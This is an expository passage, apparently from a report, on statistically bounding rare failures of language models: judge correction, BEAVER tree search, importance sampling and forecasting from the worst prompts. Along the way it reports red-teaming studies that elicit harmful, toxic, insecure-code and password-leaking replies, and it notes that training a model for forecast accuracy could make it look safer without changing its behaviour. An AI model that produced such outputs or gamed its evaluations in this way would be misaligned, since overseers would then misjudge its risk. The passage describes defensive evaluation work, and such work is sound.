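Sensitivity, however, is an average over kinds of failure. Suppose all the labelled failures are forbidden refund promises, and the judge catches 90 percent of those. The generator also misstates customers' legal rights in another 0.1 percent of replies. Nobody thought to look for these errors, and the judge flags them only as often as it flags good replies. The true failure rate is now 0.2 percent, but the judge flags the same share of replies as it would without the legal errors, so the corrected estimate is still 0.1 percent. Running the judge on a million more replies would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate. The bound on new kinds of failure that Li and colleagues proposed doesn't help either, because it relies on somebody noticing the failures as they arrive.

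Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the exact size of the error. If the judge's rates are s₀ and t₀ on the labelled cases but s* and t* on the new ones, the corrected estimate is off, even with unlimited data, by

[p(s* − s₀) + (1 − p)(t₀ − t*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

In the shop's case, s* is 45.5 percent, the average of 90 percent on refund promises and 1 percent on legal errors, and the formula gives an underestimate of 0.1 percentage points. The differences can be much larger. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest.

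They also prove that the labelled set must contain both passes and failures for every type of case that occurs in use, and that the judge must be able to tell the two apart. Otherwise, without further assumptions, the tester can report only a range as wide as the share of cases that lack such labels. If 2 percent of the shop's replies concern legal rights and nobody has labelled a failure among them, the range is 2 percentage points wide, which is far too wide to support a claim about 0.1 percent. The requirement is harder to meet with finer categories. When Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated agent runs into 48 types, 600 labels adequately covered types that made up 21 percent of the runs, and 4,800 labels covered 81 percent.

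Their remedy is for people to check a random sample of the actual outputs, with known probabilities of selection. Because the sample is random, it doesn't matter what the judge tends to miss. The shop could have people read all 109 flagged replies, to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the replies that passed. But to show that fewer than 0.1 percent of the passed replies are failures, they would have to read 2,995 of them and find no failures, which is as many as they would have had to read without a judge. Audits save far more work when failures are common. In the simulation with 48 types, checking 12 percent of runs gave success rates that were off by about 2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to rank agents, but the error is 20 times the failure rate the shop wants to detect.

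*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and refers the case to a person if it remains unsure. The method limits, with a stated confidence, the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. This limit does little to ensure that the judge catches rare failures. At the shop, a judge that marked every reply as acceptable would miss every failure but be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. The method also depends on the judge being unsure about the cases it would get wrong, and an unfamiliar kind of failure may not make it unsure.

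The correction therefore holds for kinds of failure that the labels represent in the right proportions, and a random audit can cover the other kinds only if the reader recognises them. The size of the output space matters here because the router can confuse its ten queues in only 90 ways. The shop could collect examples of each, but nobody can list all the ways that free text can go wrong.

### Generating and recognising valid answers

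*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a link between how often a base model produces errors and how well it can recognise them. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. For each prompt c, let V_c be the set of valid responses and E_c the set of plausible but wrong ones. The proof assumes that the training data contain only valid responses.

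They turn the model into a classifier and give it a test. Half the test items are valid responses drawn as in the training data, and half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random. The model counts as answering "valid" if it gives a response a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. If err is the probability that the model generates a wrong response, and err_iiv is its error rate on this "is it valid?" test, then

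err ≥ 2 err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ.

Here max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses above the threshold and the total probability that the training data gives them. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof is short when there is only one prompt. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and 2 err_iiv is the sum of their rates:

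- It accepts some wrong responses. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so their share of all wrong responses is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
- It rejects some valid responses. Their probability in the training data is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to everything below the threshold. That probability belongs partly to wrong responses, which count towards err, and partly to valid ones, which together have at most |V|/|E| because each has at most 1/|E|.

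Adding these up gives the inequality.

The number of possible outputs affects the inequality through the ratio of valid to wrong responses. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5 percent. If the model misclassifies a quarter of the test items, it must generate wrong dates at least 49 percent minus δ of the time. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio is 1 and the inequality sets no minimum error rate. The same happens with free text if one prompt has as many valid responses as another has wrong ones, however large both numbers are.

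For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) opt,

where C is the smallest number of choices and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve on the validity test, using any threshold. The factor in front is 1 for two choices and 1.8 for ten, and it never exceeds 2. Moving from the router's ten queues to an unlimited number of answers therefore raises the minimum error rate by at most a ninth, if the validity test is equally hard.

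The theorem doesn't show that a finished assistant must fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors by answering a fixed set of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others, though its δ would be large. The theorem also doesn't give testers an upper bound on failures.

A judge of free text can score almost perfectly on the validity test and still catch none of the errors the generator makes, because the test uses random errors. The inequality implies that a well-calibrated model that rarely generates errors must do well on this test, provided wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. But suppose the shop's generator writes one particular forbidden promise in 1 of every 1,000 replies. The promise adds 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate, yet it will almost never appear in the test, because it is one of a vast number of possible bad replies. If it did appear,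 the classifier would accept it, because the generator assigns it a high probability. For the router, a randomly chosen wrong queue matches any particular mistake one time in nine, so a test on random errors also covers the mistakes it really makes.

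## Can failures too rare to sample be bounded?

A generator that samples its replies can pass a test on a prompt and fail when it next receives the same prompt. If e is the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and customers send the prompt n times, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If the failure probability e is 1 in 10,000, a single test will almost certainly find no failure, but 10,000 repetitions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

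Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such prompts are. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open models. When the models always picked the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6 percent of requests and Olmo-3-7B on 0.3 percent. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, at least one was judged harmful for 74 percent of requests to Llama and 18 percent to Olmo. Some of these may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests even if every reply were harmless. Olmo's 18 percent suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

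The cause is random sampling. A router could use it too, but only the generator has too many outputs to list. Two main methods go beyond plain sampling. One searches the tree of possible replies to a single prompt, and the other measures how likely each of many prompts is to elicit the failure, then extrapolates to a larger number of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly divides recent methods into those for rare inputs and those for rare outputs.

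### Searching the tree of replies

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe the program that the Lumos researchers used to bound email leaks. BEAVER keeps a tree of partial replies, each with its probability, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks the most probable text that it hasn't yet resolved.
2. If the text is unfinished, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds the continuations to the tree.
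3. If the text is finished, the judge marks it as pass or fail.

At any moment, the elicitation probability is at least the total probability of the failed replies and at most 1 minus the total probability of the passed ones. The gap between these bounds is the probability of everything unresolved.

As a small example, suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, "sorry", "refund" and an end marker, and its replies are at most two words long. The judge fails any reply that contains "refund". The model starts with "sorry" 80 percent of the time, ends immediately 15 percent of the time, and starts with "refund" 5 percent of the time. After "sorry", it ends 70 percent of the time, adds another "sorry" 20 percent of the time, and adds "refund" 10 percent of the time.

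| Step | Most probable unresolved text | Probability | What happens | Bounds on elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing written yet | 1.00 | Model call 1 gives "sorry" 0.80, empty reply 0.15, "refund" 0.05 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "sorry", unfinished | 0.80 | Model call 2 gives "sorry" and end 0.56, "sorry sorry" 0.16, "sorry refund" 0.08 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "sorry", finished | 0.56 | Judge passes it | 0 to 0.44 |
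| 4 | "sorry sorry" | 0.16 | Judge passes it | 0 to 0.28 |
| 5 | Empty reply | 0.15 | Judge passes it | 0 to 0.13 |
| 6 | "sorry refund" | 0.08 | Judge fails it | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| 7 | "refund", unfinished | 0.05 | Model call 3, after which the judge fails every continuation | 0.13 exactly |

If the shop tolerates failures in up to 10 percent of replies, the prompt is still undecided after step 6, and step 7 shows that its failure rate exceeds the limit. The program could have avoided the third model call by failing the unfinished text as soon as "refund" appeared, since no later word can undo it. BEAVER takes this shortcut when the judge's rule allows it.

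The bounds hold with certainty because the program adds up the model's own probabilities instead of estimating them. They hold after every step, so a tester can stop at any time. Normally the program stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program of this type can reach the tolerance with fewer model calls than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so every such program must expand all the unfinished texts above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. Another search rule can still settle more prompts. In one experiment on insecure code, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as safe, while a rule that favoured branches where failures had already appeared certified 73, with 30 percent more model calls.

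### What the search could decide

The 2026 revision of the paper reports tests on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks had 300 prompts, and every prompt combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In the first task, the models had to complete an email address, which was checked against a list of 3,294 real addresses. In the second, they had to continue a piece of C or C++ code, and a set of rules flagged insecure code. In the third, they had to finish a sentence that invited toxic language, and a toxicity classifier assessed the result.

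Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if at least 90 percent of the reply probability passes. A "safe" prompt may therefore fail up to one time in ten, which is 100 times the 0.1 percent limit in the shop's claim. Adding up the results for all five models gives 1,500 verdicts per task:

| Task | Length cap | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average model calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
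| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many toxic-text prompts as a sampling program did, with fewer than a quarter of the model calls. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many and left 46 percent of the prompts undecided. On email addresses, the two programs produced almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many calls.

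The sampling program in this comparison, like BEAVER, is designed to reach certainty, so it adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it has drawn and gains nothing from a repeat. Most testers would use a statistical test instead. A tester who accepts 95 percent confidence can certify a prompt as safe at the 10 percent limit after 29 clean replies, which takes at most 928 model calls if each reply is limited to 32 tokens. A Bonferroni correction for 300 prompts raises this to 83 clean replies. Identifying a risky prompt can take fewer replies. If the first three all fail, the elicitation probability is almost certainly above 10 percent, because such a run would otherwise happen at most once in 1,000 attempts. The 7.6 therefore measures how much better BEAVER is at reaching certainty, and doesn't mean that ordinary sampling would have missed most of these prompts.

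BEAVER has an advantage over ordinary sampling when a failure is concentrated in a few texts. Suppose the shop's generator answers one message with a particular forbidden sentence 0.2 percent of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, BEAVER must find that sentence. A tester who samples needs about 1,500 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the same 0.2 percent were divided among a million wordings, each with a probability of 2 in a billion, BEAVER would reach none of them and leave them in the unresolved gap, while sampling would find one as easily as before.

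The verdicts on single prompts can also support a claim about a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger set and applied the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number that BEAVER certified as risky. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the email prompts in the larger set are risky for each model. This method works well for showing danger because it counts undecided prompts as not risky, which can only make the figure too low. A claim of safety has to count undecided prompts as risky, which leaves only 54 of the 300 prompts as certainly safe for Qwen3-4B on insecure code.

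All these results depend on the length cap. BEAVER treats a text as finished when it reaches the cap of 32 tokens, which is only a sentence or two. A longer reply that apologises first and promises a forbidden refund after the cap would pass. The method also requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it to a model that returns only text. The published bounds cover only sampling at temperature 1.

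### What determines the cost

With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are 10^80 possible replies of 16 tokens, yet BEAVER needed an average of 19 model calls for the email task. The cost is the number of unfinished texts whose probability exceeds the tolerance. Texts of the same length are mutually exclusive, so fewer than 1/tolerance of them can each have a probability above the tolerance. For a length cap L, it follows that

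model calls < L / tolerance.

With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, the number of calls is below 32,000, and the formula doesn't include vocabulary size.

Using little compute doesn't help, however, if the calls leave most of the probability unresolved, which depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. As a rough approximation, suppose the model chooses among B equally likely tokens at each step, where B is the branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured. Each text of t tokens then has probability 1/B^t.

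| Branching factor B | Calls to resolve all 32-token replies | Result at a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 1,700 | Everything resolved |
| 2 | About 4.3 billion | 1,023 calls, nothing resolved |

At B = 2, every text falls below the tolerance after ten tokens, long before any reply is finished, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1, even though both rows have the same 10^160 possible outputs. At B = 1.2, doubling the length cap to 64 tokens raises the number of calls from about 1,700 to about 580,000.

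The experiments show similar differences. For Qwen3-4B at a tolerance of 0.01, each prompt took an average of 16 calls for email addresses, 82 for toxic text and 219 for insecure code. The last two tasks have the same cap and vocabulary, so they have the same number of possible outputs. Part of the difference between them may come from the shortcut for failed beginnings, which stops the search early on toxic replies.

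Harmless variation in wording can also prevent a verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 500 chains of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on the toxicity task and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each one. The model decided to refuse in 301 chains, but BEAVER certified the answer as safe after only one of them, because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance. A model that always refused with the same sentence would be much easier to certify, although it might behave no better. The shop could lower its own costs by having the generator use a few standard replies for sensitive topics.

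Tightening the tolerance narrows the bounds slowly. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, moving from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of calls per prompt from 219 to 6,126 and lowered the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99. The average gap between the bounds shrank from 39 to 15 percentage points. If it kept shrinking at that rate, reaching a gap of 0.1 points would take hundreds of billions of calls per prompt. By contrast, 2,995 samples of 32 tokens with no failures give an upper bound of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence and take about 96,000 calls. Sampling is currently the more practical way to support a claim that failures are this rare, unless the replies are very predictable.

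### Bounding harm only from below

Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree but add up the probabilities of only the failing replies. This gives a lower bound on the elicitation probability without a matching upper bound, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

They also change how the program chooses which text to expand. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction that indicates harm. The program then prioritizes unfinished texts that are both probable and close to that direction. A bad direction would waste computation, but the bound would still be correct because the program counts only failing replies that the model can produce.

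In one experiment, researchers asked Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found no failures and gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 26 percent, which corresponds to about 12 complete replies. The guided search found failing replies with a total probability of about 2 × 10^-14, so the elicitation probability isn't zero. Many of these replies began with an odd token that the model rarely picks but that leads to a harmful answer. If these were the only failures, a service that received the prompt a billion times a day would produce one about every 120 years on average. But the total is only a lower bound, and it doesn't show whether the true probability is far higher. With Llama-3.2-3B and a similar prompt, the bound was about 4 × 10^-7 at temperature 1.0 and 4 × 10^-19 at temperature 0.2.

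Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts from each of two tasks, with a similar budget. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, the method certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. The method also did worse in the other three comparisons. But certifying a prompt as risky required failures to exceed 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed the method to find far rarer failures, so the comparison doesn't show which program is better at finding those.

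### Estimating the elicitation probability

A tester who can accept an estimate without a guarantee has a cheaper option. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the change. They make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's activations. Each failing reply counts not as 1 but as

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

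Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies fail, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each failing reply. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The method needs access to the model's weights. Its estimates are right on average, but if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, a typical estimate will be too low. The researchers checked their results against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10^-12.

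They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the elicitation probability. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19 percent. Even with a perfect bound for one prompt, the shop would therefore know little about similar prompts, and it can't run a search for every message its customers might send.

### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

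Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the highest elicitation probability among all the queries a model will receive after release, using a much smaller set of test queries. They assume that both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

Each elicitation probability can be written as 10^-a, so that a is 6 for one in a million. The forecast assumes that a for the worst query shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, the shop might measure 999 messages and find that the tenth-highest probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. About 1 message in 100 reaches the first level and about 1 in 1,000 reaches the second, so a tenfold increase in messages reduces a from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the eight messages in between fit the same pattern, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 messages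 is a = 4/1.5 = 2.67, or a probability of about 1 in 460. For 100,000 messages it is about 1 in 60.

In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability e to a score,

score = −log(−log e),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher on the other axis. They then extend the line to the number of queries expected in use. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the highest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight at high scores.

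The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a rival method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

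In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. A tester can calculate that in a single run of the model, but it leaves out every other way to convey the same facts. The line needs only one score per input, which could also be a classifier's probability for a wrong label. The size of the output space affects the forecast because, for a generator, measuring the full elicitation probability takes the most work. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale by sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which adapts a simulation technique from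 physics, suggests using more accurate estimates of the full elicitation probability as inputs to the forecast.

### Why a forecast is not a bound

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low about a third of the time, but a 95 percent upper bound allows at most 5 percent. The researchers don't give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and list adding them as future work.

Suppose the shop measures 900 messages and all their elicitation probabilities are below 1 percent. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the binomial formula gives 95 percent confidence that at most 0.33 percent of messages are above that level. Among 90,000 messages, that could still be about 300, and the formula doesn't limit how far above 1 percent their probabilities are. The forecast is more precise only because it assumes that the straight line continues.

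The trend will not continue if a rare kind of message is missing from the test set. If messages about a product recall make up 1 in 5,000, a set of 900 has an 84 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about 18. No calculation based on the other messages can show how the generator answers the recall messages. This can happen even when the test and deployment messages come from the same distribution, as the method requires.

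Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the forecast error into three parts:

- Random noise in the highest test scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high when it uses ten scores.
- Curvature in the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.
- Rare kinds of input that are missing from the test set, which make it too low.

The researchers tested their forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of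 about 60.

Angell and colleagues report a more favourable test. They pooled 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings of each, then used 30 percent of the pool to predict the worst case in the other 70 percent, with close results. But the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both sets, so the first set was very unlikely to miss a kind of request that appeared in the second. The WildChat result is better evidence of what happens with ordinary traffic, although it concerns only one kind of failure and one collection of prompts.

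### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. A model could make the forecast accurate by becoming riskier, so their main method blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score.

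They tried this on a small model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3 percent of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with a factor below 6 when the model was trained only to leak less. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely altered the model reduced the error by a factor of about 3.

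This kind of training could make a model look safer without changing its behaviour, because the score in the password test covered only the first token of the reply. The researchers therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of two versions of a larger model, the original and the trained one. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. However, the new test prompts were all of kinds used in training, so the results don't show that the forecast would hold for kinds of prompt missing from the training set.

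## Can inputs be divided so that a few tests speak for many?

Missing kinds of prompt would matter less if the shop could list every kind of message it receives and test each one. In partition testing, which is based on this idea, the tester divides the input space into cells that don't overlap, tries a few inputs from each, and treats the results as evidence about the rest of the cell. A cell is homogeneous if the system passes on all of its inputs or fails on all of them. If every cell is homogeneous, one test per cell is enough, however many inputs the cells contain.

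In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain why testers can't count on finding such cells. A tester could construct them by grouping inputs by both the output the program gives and the output it should give. For the router, this makes at most 100 cells, 10 in which it picks the right queue and 90 in which it mistakes one particular queue for another. Every cell is homogeneous, and the router is correct exactly when those 90 are empty. But the tester doesn't know which messages belong in the 90, and finding them was the purpose of testing. Hamlet and Taylor call this kind of partition "perfectly useless for testing". For the reply generator, nearly every reply would need its own cell. A short list of outputs therefore makes the ideal partition smaller but no easier to use.

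### What dividing the inputs gains

Practical partitions use features the tester can observe, such as the topic or language of a message. The cells then contain both passes and failures, so the tester has to decide how many tests to run in each. Suppose half of the shop's messages are in English and half in French, and the generator fails on 2 percent of the French ones and none of the English ones. The shop can run 100 tests.

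| How the shop picks 100 messages | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all messages | 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4 percent |
| 50 from each language | 1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6 percent |
| All French | 1 − 0.98^100 = 86.7 percent |
| All English | 0 |

Dividing the messages by language adds 0.2 percentage points. Knowing which language causes problems adds 23 points, but a shop that suspects the wrong language finds nothing.

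Hamlet and Taylor's simulations also showed small gains from partition testing. They extended earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, which used 25 cells with one test in each. Each cell had a 2 percent chance of failing on almost every input, and otherwise failed on less than 5 percent of inputs. In one set of trials, partition testing found a failure 75 percent of the time and random testing 66 percent. Duran and Ntafos had calculated that 32 random tests would do as well as the 25 partition tests. Making the cells more homogeneous hardly changed the comparison. Partition testing did clearly better only when extra tests went to cells where failures were likely.

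Very narrow cells can help more. If the shop had 100 equally common kinds of message and the generator always failed on one of them, one test of each kind would certainly find the failure, while 100 random tests would find it only 63.4 percent of the time. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that are likely to be faulty, such as those with a history of failure or written by the least experienced programmer. The shop could concentrate on topics that have led to complaints.

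A tester who has no such suspicions can allocate tests in proportion to the size of each cell. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review a theorem that this is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. If cell i contains a share w_i of the inputs and fails at rate θ_i, the chance that all n tests pass is

∏ (1 − θ_i)^(n w_i) ≤ (1 − Σ w_i θ_i)^n.

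The right-hand side is the chance that n random tests all pass. The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, and the two sides are equal when every cell fails at the same rate. No other allocation has this guarantee, because any other would give some cell less than its proportional share, and all the failures might be in that cell.

The theorem also means that proportional testing that finds no failures supports the same upper bound on the failure rate as random testing that finds none, about 3 percent for 100 tests at 95 percent confidence. If the shop measures a cell's size by its share of expected messages, the bound applies to ordinary use. In experiments with errors planted in published programs, proportional testing with equal cells and one test in each was on average 7.5 percent more effective than random testing, and at most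 27 percent more effective. Chen and colleagues don't claim that proportional allocation is best for a tester who knows something about where the failures are.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

A clever partition doesn't reduce the number of tests needed for a strong claim. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that running one test in each of 100 cells without a failure gives high confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 25. Claiming that it is below 1 in a million still takes millions of failure-free tests that resemble ordinary use.

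Tests that are good at finding faults may be poor at improving reliability. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) points out that a method can find many faults that hardly ever cause failures and miss a few that often do. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an older study of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

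That comparison counts all failures as equally bad. But a fault that appears once in 5,000 years may deserve attention if it could kill somebody. Hamlet and Taylor say that partitioning the inputs is the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be too rare to appear in random tests. Such a search can show that a hazard exists, but a search that finds nothing gives little information about how often the hazard might occur.

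### A reliability estimate built from cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use a partition to estimate how often a classifier fails in use. Their main example is a classifier that assigns points on a square to one of two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between two known points with different correct labels. Here it was 0.004013, on a square with sides of length 1. The researchers made the cells slightly smaller, with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. If points of different classes are never closer than the measured distance, each cell has a single correct label.
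2. Find that label. If a cell contains known points, they supply it. If the cell is empty, the classifier labels random points from it and the majority wins. If known points in a cell have different labels, the method assumes that the classifier always fails there.
3. Sample points from each cell and calculate λ_i, the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Estimate Op_i, the probability that the next input in use falls in cell i, and add up the weighted failure rates:

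λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

The estimated failure probability λ was 0.49 percent. The unweighted average over the cells was only 0.30 percent, because mistakes tended to occur near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were most common.

On ordinary test data, however, the same classifier was wrong 1.8 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues say the low average over the cells shows that the classifier is robust to small changes, but this doesn't explain which figure a user should believe. Their method assumes that the data match expected use. If they do, the test error directly estimates the same probability, and the two figures should be close. The vote in empty cells may explain part of the gap, because if the classifier is consistently wrong in one of those cells, its wrong answer wins the vote and counts as correct.

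The published upper bound, at 97.5 percent confidence, is 0.4899 percent, only just above the estimate. This matches the paper's formula only if the number labelled as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the formula gives a bound of about 0.88 percent.

The method becomes impractical as inputs gain dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's brightness into only two ranges would create 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. That is far more than the 10^160 possible 32-token messages, even though a digit classifier has only ten labels.

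Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for the photographs in CIFAR-10, and divided up the compressed space. They examined only the cells with the highest expected use:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Error on ordinary test images | 2.4 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Estimated failure probability | 3.7 percent | 23.4 percent |
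| Computing time, from the reported time per cell | About 20 hours | About 43 hours |

The estimates are higher than the test errors because the method also tries slightly altered images, which these classifiers often get wrong. Zhao and colleagues give no upper bound for either problem. They also note that compression makes it easier to estimate which images are common but doesn't reduce the number of cells in the original pixel space.

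Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, avoid examining every cell by choosing regions at random and weighting the results by expected use. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and barrels, and to a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. This keeps the amount of testing manageable, but the confidence comes mainly from random sampling, as it does in the coin model. Each test result applies to slightly altered versions of the same image, and any conclusion about the remaining inputs depends on the regions having been chosen at random.

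### What breaks for free text

The cell model requires all inputs in a cell to share one correct label, which they often don't when the output is free text. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days, and two customers ask to return kettles, one bought 29 days ago and the other 31. The router should send both messages to the returns queue, so they can share a cell. The reply generator should say yes to the first customer and no to the second, so the messages need separate cells when testing the generator.

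A larger output space can therefore require smaller cells, because the system can make finer distinctions. If each message has one correct queue, the router's messages fall into at most ten groups by correct answer. A generator that copies out 12-digit order numbers needs up to 10^12 groups.

The problem does not arise if the shop's rule is the same for every message, such as its ban on certain refund promises. The shop can apply such a rule to a cell of any size, although the failure rate may still vary within the cell.

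Even when a model can only choose from a short list of labels, this method fails if the input is text. "Please cancel my order" and "Please cancel my account" differ by one word but might belong in different queues. If distance is the number of changed words, cells small enough to separate these messages would contain only one message each. Measuring distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, doesn't solve this either. Zhao points out that two prompts can have similar embeddings but different acceptable answers.

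The vote in empty cells fails too, because, as with randomized smoothing, no single reply is likely to get a majority. The shop could group replies with the same meaning, but the most common answer might still be wrong.

Even prompts with the same acceptable answers can have very different failure rates, and one test can't represent a cell that contains such prompts. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, altered LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Angell and colleagues found that elicitation probabilities can vary just as sharply between rewordings.

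Zhao proposes defining cells by the task the customer wants done, then estimating how often customers use each wording or format. A random sample from that distribution can support a claim about the whole cell, though the shop would need records of real messages to estimate it. The same approach applies to image classifiers.

### What groups of inputs can still support

The shop can divide its messages by topic, language or type of hazard and calculate a separate binomial bound for each group. The groups don't have to be homogeneous, as long as the tests are random draws from each one.

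Suppose the shop receives messages in ten equally common languages and tests 300 in each without a failure. The 3,000 clean tests support an overall failure probability below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For any one language, the bound is 1 percent. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises each to about 1.8 percent.

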